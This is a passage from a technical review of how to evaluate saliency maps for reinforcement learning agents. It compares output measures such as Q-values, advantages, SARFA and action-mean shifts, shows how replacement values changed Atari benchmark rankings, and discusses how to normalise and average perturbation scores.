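The margin becomes negative exactly when a DQN would switch to another action, and it is unaffected by both A and C in the example. It also suits what *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls contrastive explanations, which give the reason an agent chose one behaviour over another. The margin works badly when two actions do nearly the same thing, such as moving right and moving right while firing. The chosen action's lead over its near-duplicate is then always close to zero, so the margin does little to explain why the agent didn't go left. Grouping equivalent actions before computing the margin would solve this, but the experimenter has to know which actions are equivalent.

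A coarser option is to record only whether the agent still picks $\hat a$. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models that classify text, measuring how often the predicted class flips as words are removed. According to the paper, the flip rate depends on crossing a boundary between classes, so a method that measures changes in probability perfectly need not score best. For a DQN, the flip rate records the only change that affects play, and it doesn't depend on the reward scale. But a single state gives only a yes or no at each step, and the flip rate doesn't register a perturbation that removes 90 per cent of the margin but leaves the action unchanged. An experimenter therefore needs many states to get a smooth curve.

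Chen and colleagues measure the choice between actions differently. They find which action each feature supports most strongly, take a vote among the features near the agent, and record how often the winning action matches the DQN's. This usefully tests whether a map contains enough information to predict an action. However, the rule for which features count as near comes from human knowledge of the game, so a high score reflects that rule as well as the map.

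All these measures single out the chosen action. A divergence instead compares the whole distribution of actions before and after a removal:

$$D(x)=\sum_a \pi(a|x^{(0)})\log\frac{\pi(a|x^{(0)})}{\pi(a|x)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It starts at zero and rises, so $D$ replaces the drop in the AOPC formula. It seems to suit a stochastic policy, where the agent will eventually take every action that has a reasonable probability. But it is too broad for explaining a single decision. In the example, it gives 0.45 both for B, which reverses the decision, and for C, which makes an already rejected action worse. Noise Sensitivity, which sums squared changes over all actions, is even worse when applied to Q-values, where it would give region A a score of 24 and region B a score of 2.

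### The critic's state value

An actor-critic agent also outputs a state value, and the experimenter can simply track it:

$$f_V(x)=V(x)$$

The change in state value is the right measure for a map of the critic, but a poor one for a map meant to explain an action. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the critic helps to train the actor but is not used to choose actions afterwards. Removing a region could therefore halve the state value without changing any action probability.

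The state value is also only a prediction of the return, so a fall in the critic's output doesn't show that the agent would do worse. In the road sign example, covering the distance on the sign might lower the output of a critic that relies on it, while the car still follows the arrow and arrives on time.

### Continuous actions

A continuous-control policy has no list of actions to compare. Many such policies draw each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As Beechey and colleagues point out, the probability of any exact action is then zero, and they propose explaining the mean action instead. The corresponding measure for a perturbation curve is how far the mean moves:

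$$d(x)=\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(x^{(0)})\rVert$$

Like the divergence, $d$ replaces the drop in the AOPC formula. Because it measures distance from the original action, it avoids the problem that a strong command can be a large negative number. But it adds quantities that may have different units or consequences, such as a steering angle and a braking force. It also counts a shift that makes no practical difference as much as a shift of the same size that causes a crash.

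*ARB4WM* (2026) uses the shift of the mean to make saliency maps for four Dreamer-family agents, which learn a model of their environment and use it to train a policy. The agents' task was to reach for a target with a simulated arm, and the maps covered only the 20th frame of one episode. This shows that the measure is practical for current agents, although one frame is too little to say much about the agents.

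An alternative is the log-density that the altered policy gives to the original action. For independent components it is, apart from a constant,

$$\log\pi(\hat a|x)=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(\hat a_i-\mu_i(x))^2}{2\sigma_i(x)^2}+\log\sigma_i(x)\right]$$

If $\hat a$ is the original mean and the standard deviations don't change, the log-density falls by half the sum of the squared shifts in the mean, with each shift measured in standard deviations. Suppose a policy's standard deviation is 0.1 for steering and 0.5 for braking. A shift of 0.2 in steering lowers the log-density by 2, while a shift of 0.4 in braking lowers it by only 0.32, even though the braking shift is larger by plain distance.

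Measuring shifts this way makes the components comparable only if the standard deviations are meaningful. In many agents they mostly reflect how much the algorithm explored during training, and a user who always executes the mean action can ignore them. The log-density can also fall when the mean does not change. For example, if a removal doubles one standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2, the log-density of the mean action falls by about 0.69. A deterministic policy has no density, so the distance is the safer choice for such a policy.

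*STAR* (2026) turns a robot's action into a single score by projecting it onto the direction of the action the policy selected, and holds that direction fixed while computing gradients. This is the continuous version of keeping the action fixed. *STAR* uses the score for gradient maps, but it could also serve as a decision function. But the projection misses sideways changes. If the original action is (1, 0) and the altered one is (1, 1), the projection is still 1 although the robot now moves diagonally. The score is also undefined when the selected action is zero, which may mean "hold still".

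The inputs that most change an agent's immediate action are not always the ones that matter most for its task. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested a robot policy on 30 manipulation tasks by replacing the inputs ranked most important and running each task again. Each input was a camera view, joint readings or an instruction during one phase of a task. Ranking the inputs by the immediate change in action gave a deletion score of 0.670, where a higher score means a greater loss of success. Ranking them by their effect on task success gave 0.810, and ranking them randomly gave 0.278. The immediate change in action therefore identified much of what the policy needed, but not all of it. The policy learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, and the inputs were much coarser than pixels, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents.

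### SARFA and the case for action-specific measures

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) because they thought existing maps highlighted too much. In one of their chess positions, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. White's queen is the equivalent of region A. It has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so maps based on the Q-value or the state value highlight it.

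SARFA starts with the softmax probability $P$ over the Q-values, with a temperature of 1, and measures how far a perturbation lowers it for the chosen action:

$$\Delta p=P(x^{(0)},\hat a)-P(x,\hat a)$$

Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. A second part, relevance, measures whether the perturbation also rearranges the other actions. It applies a softmax to the Q-values of every action except $\hat a$, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$, and compares that distribution before and after:

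$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(x^{(0)})\big)}$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are rearranged more. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

For region A, $\Delta p$ and the score are both zero. For region B, $\Delta p$ is 0.41, $K$ is 0.85 and the score is 0.55. Huber and colleagues print the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order, which would give B a score of 0.54. The difference is small here but could be larger in other states.

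The argument for specificity is strong, as region A illustrates, but the argument for relevance is more doubtful. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. But if the pawn makes b4 worse, it is part of the reason Stockfish chose b6 instead. Whether a saliency map should highlight the pawn depends on whether an explanation of a move includes the reasons for rejecting the others.

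The relevance term can also reverse a sensible ranking. If removing a fourth region, D, raises the value of the third action from 8 to 14, the probability of the first action falls by 0.65, compared with 0.41 for region B. The agent then prefers the third action by a margin of 4, compared with 1 for B. But $K$ falls to 0.44, so D scores 0.52, below B's 0.55. A user who wants to know what would change the agent's choice would want D to rank first.

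The evidence for including $K$ comes from studies with chess players. Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and the harmonic mean matched their choices better than either part alone or the other combinations that Puri and colleagues tried. In a separate study with 40 players, solvers got 72 per cent of puzzles right with SARFA maps and 57 per cent with no map. Both results suggest that the maps are useful to chess players, but Huber and colleagues fault the comparison with experts for not measuring faithfulness.

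SARFA also perturbs one feature at a time, so it can miss features that work together, and in its original form it can't show that an empty square mattered. These limits apply to the saliency map, and a perturbation-based metric can use SARFA's idea of specificity without the rest of the method by tracking an advantage, a probability or a margin.

### The Q-value and advantage results on Atari

The main test of how much the choice of output matters is a 2022 benchmark by Huber and colleagues. They trained one DQN on each of four Atari games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For 1,000 states per game, the researchers compared random maps with saliency maps from Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, SARFA, RISE and three variants of LIME.

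They scored each map by insertion, uncovering 84 pixels at a time and recording the output for the original action after each step. They left out deletion because they thought it was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Each map got two scores, one using the Q-value divided by its value on the intact input and the other using the estimated advantage, and higher is better for both.

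The table gives the mean areas under the insertion curve when the replacement value was black. The LIME column shows the best of the three variants for each row, which slightly overstates LIME's performance.

| Game and output | Occlusion | SARFA | Best LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
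| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method. They conclude that Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches is suited to finding which objects mattered to the agent's estimate of the state, and SARFA to finding which objects mattered to its choice of action.

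In all four games, Occlusion does better than SARFA on the Q-value and worse on the advantage, which supports that reading. Both methods made their maps by blacking out small regions, so they differ mainly in how they score the resulting change. The maps also fit this explanation, since SARFA was the only method that did not highlight the score display in Pac-Man.

This result is partly to be expected, because each method wins on the output closest to its own formula. Occlusion ranks pixels by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls when they are blacked out, and the Q-value test with black replacement measures nearly the same thing. SARFA's $\Delta p$, like the advantage, ignores any change that all the actions share. The result is good evidence that the two outputs reflect different information in the network, but weaker evidence that either method is especially good at finding it.

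The split between maps that do well on the Q-value and maps that do well on the advantage is also incomplete. In Pac-Man, Occlusion's advantage score is about 20 times the random baseline and the second best of all the maps, so a user can learn a good deal about the choice of action from its map. In Space Invaders, a LIME variant scores better than Occlusion on the Q-value.

Breakout fits the pattern least. LIME scores highest there on both outputs, although it is not designed to isolate the choice of action, so a user would not need a separate method for each output. Occlusion falls below the random baseline on the advantage, and SARFA falls below it on the Q-value. SARFA's gap, 1.97 against 2.13, is small beside standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.1, so it is safer to say that SARFA did no better than random. LIME removes whole patches of similar colour, which may suit a wall of bricks better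 than removing tiny squares. The settings may also have contributed, because Huber and colleagues tuned every method on ten states chosen to represent play in Pac-Man, using the same insertion metric that they later reported.

A cleaner test would keep one method's perturbations the same and change only the formula that turns outputs into saliency scores. Huber and colleagues came close to this when they tried Occlusion with and without a softmax. With black patches of 2 by 2 pixels, the version without a softmax did better. But the published tuning score adds the Q-value and advantage results, so we can't tell from it whether the softmax helped with the advantage and hurt with the Q-value, as their interpretation would imply.

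The benchmark also covers only DQN agents. No comparable study seems to have scored several saliency methods on more than one output of a policy-gradient or continuous-control agent yet. The distinction between estimating a situation and choosing an action should apply to these agents too, since it follows from what the outputs mean, but the ranking of methods may not. Even among the DQN agents, the ranking changed when the perturbation used random pixels instead of black ones.

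## How to remove information from an observation

A neural network has no input value that means "unknown", so an experimenter has to remove a feature by overwriting it with another value, and the agent then responds to that value. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to. The result of a perturbation test therefore depends on both the saliency map and the replacement value. In one Atari game, changing only the replacement value moved a saliency method from the top of the ranking to below the random baseline.

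### What an experimenter can remove

On an Atari screen, the experimenter can remove single pixels, square patches or whole objects. Removing single pixels requires no guess about the size of the features that matter, but removing one pixel from a ball leaves the ball recognizable. Patches remove more at once but can cut through objects. Whole objects match the way people describe a game, but the experimenter has to find each object's pixels and combine their saliency scores into one score per object.

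When the observation is a stack of frames, the experimenter must also choose which frames to mask. Huber and colleagues define a pixel as a screen location with four values, one for each frame in the DQN's input, so uncovering a pixel uncovers it in all four frames. Blacking out a Breakout brick in only the newest frame makes it look as if the ball has just destroyed it, while blacking it out in all four makes it look as if it has been missing for some time.

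Masking the same location in all four frames of an observation doesn't completely remove a moving object. Suppose the ball is in column 10 in the oldest frame and in columns 13, 16 and 19 in the next three. Blacking out column 19 in every frame removes only the newest image of the ball, and the agent can still work out where the ball is from the other three. To remove the ball completely, the experimenter has to mask the ball's own location in each frame.

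Another option is to remove whole frames. Replacing the three older frames with copies of the newest one keeps every object's position but removes all motion, which tests whether the agent uses motion. However, four identical frames look like a paused game, which the agent may rarely have seen in training.

Perturbing only the current frame, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their recurrent agents, leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. In one Pong scene, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They explain that the ball moves deterministically, so the agent needs to attend to it only slightly from frame to frame. The agent may therefore have been using its memory of the ball's path. If so, a test that perturbs only the current frame would make the ball seem unimportant even though the agent was relying on it.

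Greydanus and colleagues also perturbed the agent's memory by shrinking the numbers that the recurrent layer carries from frame to frame by 1 per cent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. To remove an object from memory, an experimenter could mask it in a series of earlier frames and run them through the network again with the recorded actions. The experimenter would have to choose how far back to go, and a long series of masked frames could put the memory into a state that never arose in training.

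A state vector lists quantities such as positions, speeds and joint angles, and has no equivalent of an image's black background. Zero is usually a meaningful value, since a speed of zero means that something is standing still. Kim and Park replaced a robot's joint readings with their averages over recorded play, but averaging can produce a combination of readings that can't occur. Many simulators describe an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. If an arm points in every direction equally often, the sine and cosine both average zero, so their squares add up to 0 instead.

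If an observation vector has only a few discrete entries, the experimenter can search through the possible changes instead of choosing a replacement value. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest changes to a state that make an agent choose a different action. It also finds the connected region of states around the original in which the action stays the same. The search is exact, but it requires the state to be a list of discrete features, and a game screen has too many possible combinations of pixel values to search exhaustively.

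### What each replacement value does

Painting pixels black erases objects in many Atari games because black is close to the background colour. The result can look like a valid state with a different meaning. Blacking out bricks in Breakout leaves fewer bricks to hit, so a lower Q-value may be a correct estimate for the new screen. Blacking out a ghost in Pac-Man makes the maze safer, so the Q-value may rise. This would lower the AOPC even though the ghost matters to the agent. Blacking out pixels that are already black also has no effect, so it can't show that an empty space mattered.

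Filling a region with grey changes empty space as well as objects, but a grey square on a black background looks like a new object. Greydanus and colleagues object to any constant colour because it adds colour and edges. In their example, a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Random noise adds many small edges. If the experimenter draws new noise for each frame in a stack, it also adds flicker, which the agent may respond to as motion.

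Greydanus and colleagues chose blur to avoid adding such information. They mix the original frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$, using a mask $M$ that is strongest at the chosen location and fades out around it:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the images. Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding uncertainty about position, because it spreads the ball's pixels over the surrounding area. But the ball leaves a faint smudge, so its approximate position is still visible. Blur barely moves or fades a large object, although it can make the digits of a score unreadable.

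The average of many frames preserves walls and other fixed scenery, but it shows only faint traces of moving objects where they spend much of their time. Replacing pixels with this average therefore removes a moving object, such as a ghost, more thoroughly than a wall.

A linear model shows exactly how the replacement value affects the ranking. If the output is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, replacing pixel $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

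$$w_i(x_i-r_i)$$

Suppose pixel A belongs to a bonus, with brightness 0.9 and weight 2. Pixel B is an empty spot with brightness 0 and weight −4, because an enemy there would be bad for the agent. These are the drops in output when the experimenter replaces each pixel:

| Replacement | Drop for A (bonus) | Drop for B (empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Uniform noise from 0 to 1, on average | 0.8 | 2.0 |
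| White (1) | −0.2 | 4.0 |

Pixel A is more important than B when pixels are replaced with black, but less important when they are replaced with grey. Both rankings are correct because the output rises both when the bonus is present and when the enemy is absent. Uniform noise gives the same average result as grey because its mean is 0.5. This equality holds only for linear models, but it may help explain some of the Atari results.

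### When the output changes because the input is strange

A game screen with a third of its pixels replaced by noise is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the screens the agent was trained on. If the network's output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the input, and a perturbation curve doesn't show which.

In the Atari benchmark, for example, every saliency method in the main comparison had a negative average area under the Q-value insertion curve on Breakout and Space Invaders when the replacement was random noise. Huber and colleagues explain that some agents give strongly negative values to fully perturbed screens. But the reward was the change in game score, which never falls in these games, so an accurate Q-value can't be negative. The saliency methods' scores therefore included Q-value estimates that had no sensible meaning in the game.

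A random baseline removes some of this effect because it replaces the same number of pixels. However, the random maps in the benchmark scored each pixel independently, so they uncovered scattered dots, while maps from methods like Occlusion tend to uncover connected regions. One kind of map can therefore make the screen stranger than the other, even when the pixel count is equal. Shifting each real map to a different part of the screen might be a better control, because it would keep the shape of the regions but put them in the wrong place.

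### How the replacement value changed the Atari results

Huber and colleagues ran every insertion test twice, once starting from a black screen and once from uniform random noise. They first made Occlusion maps with black patches, then repeated the test with grey patches and the same other settings. The table gives the mean areas for the Q-value, and a larger area is better.

| Game and starting screen | Black Occlusion | Grey Occlusion | Random maps |
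|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite, black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout, black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

In Pac-Man and Frostbite, black Occlusion is far above the random baseline with black insertion and below it with noise, while grey Occlusion does the opposite. A possible reason, based on the linear model, is that noise and mid-grey have the same average brightness and so may have similar effects on a network that combines neighbouring pixels. Huber and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit Breakout, where grey Occlusion does slightly worse than black Occlusion even with noise.

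SARFA's measure of the choice of action was just as sensitive. On Pac-Man's advantage, SARFA maps made with black circles scored 1.70 with black insertion but −0.74 with noise, below the random baseline of −0.22. Maps made with blurred circles scored 0.23 with black insertion and 1.12 with noise. This result surprised Huber and colleagues, because researchers use blur to avoid depending on a colour. RISE came closest to working in every condition, but it scored considerably lower than Occlusion and SARFA did in the conditions that suited them.

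For the advantage with noise insertion, random maps scored highest in the main comparison in both games, with 0.40 in Frostbite, just ahead of Noise Sensitivity at 0.38, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, just ahead of two versions of LIME at 0.87. These gaps are tiny compared with the standard deviations of 1.2 and about 4, so it is safer to conclude that none of the original maps was clearly better than chance in these tests. Grey Occlusion and blurred SARFA later beat the random maps in both games, scoring 0.66 and 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.04 and 1.02 in Space Invaders. This suggests that, at least in Frostbite, the test could detect a better ranking if the map used a suitable perturbation.

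### When the map and the metric share a perturbation

A perturbation-based map can get a high score partly because the metric repeats the experiment that produced the map. If the metric blacks out the same patches as Occlusion Sensitivity and tracks the same output, the patch ranked first by definition causes the largest drop, so no other map can have a higher AOPC after one removal. Later removals add new information because they show whether each patch's effect still holds when other patches are also missing.

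Huber and colleagues left out deletion, which reduces this overlap but does not remove it. Insertion with black still uses the same colour as a map made with black patches, and their results suggest that this was enough to give matching maps a large advantage.

When the metric and the saliency method both black out regions, a high score shows that the agent responds when those regions turn black. It does not support a general claim about what the agent uses, and it is a poor basis for comparing a black-patch map with a gradient map. An evaluator can test the general claim by adding at least one replacement value that the saliency method did not use and reporting that result separately.

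Averaging results over replacement values would hide poor performance with one of them. In Pac-Man, black Occlusion averages 1.81 over the two insertion tests and grey Occlusion averages 1.65, against 0.69 for random maps, yet each does worse than random in one of the tests. Huber and colleagues averaged the black and noise results when they tuned their methods, so a setting could score well by excelling on only one of them.

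### How the replacement value affects rankings of classifier explanations

*Back to the Baseline* studied the same problem on a larger scale in image classifiers. It scored more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only the replacement value in the deletion test. The 11 replacements included zero, random colours, two kinds of noise, mean and median colours, shuffled pixels, and changes to the image's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that an evaluator could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable replacement.

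The paper also shows that the problem affects even linear models. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so methods that rank pixels by this product get the best possible deletion score. For a linear model, these include Occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input. If noise is added to each pixel instead, the average change depends only on $w_i$, which is what a plain gradient map shows. Even a method that never perturbs the input can therefore score better with one replacement than with another.

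The paper's proof for noise seems to have a sign error. According to the proof, removing the pixels with the largest weights first minimises the deletion area. But the noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output on average. The best order should therefore be the reverse. This undermines the claim that plain gradients are optimal, but not the broader point that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

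Insertion rankings were much more stable for the ResNet50, but this may be because insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make a strange image recognisable. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the altered images were far off-distribution, measured by their distance from the nearest normal example in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from more normal images. A vision transformer, a different type of image network, had slightly less stable insertion rankings, and its deletion rankings were as unreliable as the ResNet50's.

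These findings make it harder to trust insertion tests on agents. Huber and colleagues started each test with a fully perturbed screen, and their results changed greatly with the replacement value, unlike the ResNet50 rankings. They did not measure how unusual the screens were, so it is unknown whether most of an agent's insertion score also comes from off-distribution screens.

*Back to the Baseline* found that subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area still gives an unstable score across 10 replacement values and 12 saliency methods. Blücher and colleagues had proposed this difference as a more consistent score. *Back to the Baseline* suggests that it looked more stable in earlier tests because they left out the replacements that remove the most information.

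### Possible remedies

The easiest precaution is to use several replacement values. Kim and Park compared four on a robot policy: an average image, mid-grey, heavy blur and random noise. The resulting importance rankings had rank correlations of 0.734 to 0.816 with one another, and their top three inputs overlapped by 86 to 93 per cent. They agreed much more closely than the rankings in the Atari benchmark, but Kim and Park removed whole camera views and other large inputs, not pixels. They also list only one replacement for joint readings and one for language. If they used these throughout, part of the agreement comes from inputs whose replacement never changed. They rely on the rankings rather than the exact scores, which they say may reflect a shift away from normal inputs.

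Agreement between several replacements makes a result more convincing, but all of them may produce strange inputs. *Back to the Baseline* found a trade-off in which the replacements that removed information most effectively also moved images furthest from the normal range. It proposes making a replacement for each network by searching for an image that sets the activations just before the output layer to zero. This image gave a better trade-off for classifiers, but it looked very different from one network to another. Two trained agents would therefore need different replacement images, which would make their scores hard to compare. Zero activations would also leave a DQN with Q-values equal to the biases in its last layer, which may not represent a neutral estimate.

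Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible. It could replace a Pac-Man ghost with empty corridor, but it may also restore the information the experimenter wanted to remove. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, and the prediction barely changes. In a stack of frames, an inpainting model could similarly restore a missing ball from its positions in the other frames. A saliency map might then score low because the inpainting model restored the information, not because the map is wrong.

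Another option is to take replacement values from other states that the agent has visited. Beechey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Let $C$ be the features that remain visible, $\bar C$ the removed ones, and $p$ the frequency with which the agent visits each state $s'$. Joint sampling takes the removed features from any visited state, whereas conditional sampling uses only states that match the visible features:

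$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\pi(a|s_C,s'_{\bar C})$$

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s_C)\,\pi(a|s')$$

Their road-sign example shows how joint and conditional sampling differ. A car visits two junctions equally often and follows only the arrow on each sign. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the second reads "left, 2 miles". The experimenter removes the arrow from the first sign. Joint sampling replaces it with a left arrow half the time, so the probability of turning right falls from 1 to 0.5. Conditional sampling draws the replacement only from signs that read "10 miles", which always point right, so the probability stays at 1.

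Conditional sampling fails to show that the car relies on the sign's arrow, because the distance on the sign reveals which way the arrow pointed. Joint sampling reveals this reliance, but only by creating a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which the car never encounters. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional sampling because they consider an agent's response to an invalid state uninterpretable. Joint sampling seems better suited to testing faithfulness, since the aim is to find out what information the agent uses, but its results may depend on how the agent handles impossible states.

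*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes the same choice for models in general and notes that conditional sampling usually takes a lot of computation. With game screens, almost no recorded state matches all the visible pixels, so the experimenter would need a generative model to produce candidates. Exact Shapley values have a separate problem, which *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes: they require every subset of features, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. A perturbation curve needs only one sequence of subsets, although each step may need many samples. Joint sampling takes much less computation because the experimenter can copy a patch from another recorded frame, but the patch may contain a second Pac-Man.

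The cleanest way to remove an object is to delete it in the simulator and redraw the screen, much as Atrey and colleagues edited Atari games to test claims about saliency maps. This gives the correct background and avoids most visual artefacts. If the experimenter goes back several frames, deletes the object there and repeats the recorded actions, the object disappears from the whole stack of frames that the agent observes. However, the method requires access to the game's internal state and works only for objects that aren't essential to the game. If Pac-Man were deleted, for example, no action would make sense. The method also can't test a ranking of individual pixels, so the experimenter has to score the map by object, and a map could pass that test while highlighting the wrong part of a large object.

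## Normalising scores and averaging them over states and episodes

A perturbation test gives one score per state, and a study has to combine hundreds of these scores into one number. A plain average works for class probabilities, but Q-values have no common scale. Huber and colleagues saw Pac-Man states with Q-values around 1 and others around 50. A change of 2 points is about 200% of the Q-value in the first case and about 4% in the second.

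An average of raw scores therefore mostly reflects the states with large Q-values. Suppose an experimenter compares two saliency methods by insertion in two such states:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area in the state with Q-value 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Area in the state with Q-value 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average of the raw areas | 15.45 | 17.6 |
| Average after dividing by the intact Q-value | 0.75 | 0.45 |

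Method 2 ranks higher on the raw average, which is in points of expected return. Method 1 ranks higher when each score is first divided by the return the agent expected in that state. Either average is a legitimate way to compare the methods.

### Rescaling the output

Let $t$ be the agent's output for the intact input, $b$ its output for the fully perturbed input, and $y$ its output at some step in between. Huber and colleagues compared three options: leaving $y$ as it is, dividing it by $t$, and rescaling it fully with

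$$\frac{y-b}{t-b}$$

Division by $t$ makes every insertion curve end at 1. Full rescaling also makes every curve start at 0.

If two maps have areas $A_1$ and $A_2$ in the same state, the difference between them after normalisation is

$$\frac{A_1-A_2}{c},\qquad c=1,\ \ t\ \ \text{or}\ \ t-b$$

As long as $c$ is positive, normalisation can't change which map is better in a single state, only how much that state counts in the average. Raw scores give the most weight to states where the output changes by many points, while dividing by $t$ gives extra weight to states where the agent's expected return is small. In the Pac-Man case, dividing by $t$ turns a 2-point difference into 2 when the intact Q-value is 1 and into 0.04 when it is 50.

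Division by $t$ fails when $t$ is negative or close to zero. This could easily happen in Pong, where the agent loses a point each time it misses the ball and may predict a negative total score. A negative $t$ is less likely in the four benchmark games, whose scores never fall.

Full rescaling is safer for models whose output reliably falls when the input is removed. *Saliency-R1* uses it for a vision-language model, with a blank image and the original image as the two reference points. The model's own response to a picture should usually be more likely with the picture than without it, so $t-b$ should usually be positive. But Huber and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning agents sometimes valued a fully perturbed screen more highly than the real one, which makes $t-b$ negative and inverts the curve.

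For example, let $t=10$ and $b=12$. If a good map uncovers features that support the action and the Q-value rises to 14, full rescaling gives $(14-12)/(10-12)=-1$. If a bad map uncovers features that count against the action, the Q-value falls to 6 and rescaling gives $(6-12)/(10-12)=3$, so the bad map gets the higher insertion score.

The formula can also produce very large values when $b$ and $t$ are close. If $t=10$ and $b=9.9$, a Q-value of 12 is normalised to 21. One such state among 100 would add about 0.2 to the average, even though the score is supposed to run from 0 to 1.

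For image classifiers, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) averages the curves over all images and then rescales the mean curve by its own maximum and minimum, in order to compare models whose output probabilities are calibrated differently. This method would help with agents too, because a single state with a tiny denominator could no longer dominate the average, and a maximum minus a minimum is never negative. However, the maximum and minimum come from the curve of the map being tested, so two maps for the same agent would get different scales, and a map whose curve rises far above the intact output would be penalised for it. For comparing maps, it seems better to average the curves and then divide all of them by one shared number, such as the mean intact Q-value.

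Another way to avoid the problem is to track an output that already has a fixed range. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives insertion and deletion algorithms for reinforcement learning agents that take the area under the curve of the policy's output, without rescaling. If that output is an action probability, no single state can contribute a huge score. States still differ in how far the output can move, though, because a probability of 0.95 can fall much further than a probability of 0.3.

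### Is a low standard deviation a good sign?

Huber and colleagues chose the option with the lowest standard deviation of the three. Tomsett and colleagues had suggested low standard deviation as an early sign of a reliable metric. Huber and colleagues made Occlusion maps for 1,000 Pac-Man states with 28 different settings, varying the patch size, the colour and the use of a softmax. For each setting, they computed the standard deviation of 2,000 insertion areas, one per state for each of the two replacement values. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the settings.

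| Normalisation | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
| Division by $t$ | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| Full rescaling | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They therefore divided the Q-value by $t$ and left the advantage alone.

This criterion is flawed because rescaling alone changes the standard deviation. Dividing every raw Q-value score by 5 would shrink the range of standard deviations from 5.16–10.17 to 1.03–2.03, slightly better than dividing by $t$ did, without changing how the maps compare. The same effect could explain why normalising raised the standard deviation for the advantage, since advantages are often small and dividing by a number below 1 makes every score larger. A metric that returned 0.5 for every state would be useless even though its standard deviation would be zero.

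The standard deviation also combines variation across states with variation between replacement values, because Huber and colleagues pooled the areas for black and noise replacement. In the main results, a map can score very differently with the two, so some of the spread does not come from unstable scores across states.

The case against full rescaling is stronger. Its curves all run from 0 to 1, so most areas should be roughly that size, and the choice of units can't explain a standard deviation of 165. Something must have gone badly wrong in some states, and the inverted and exploding curves explain it convincingly. The choice between raw scores and division by $t$ is much less clear.

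A fairer criterion would not depend on the units of the scores. The experimenter could subtract the random map's score from the real map's score in each state, then divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. Dividing all the scores by 5 leaves this ratio unchanged. A normalisation that increases the ratio makes real maps easier to distinguish from random ones. The published table has no mean scores or random-map scores, so we can't tell which normalisation would do best by this criterion.

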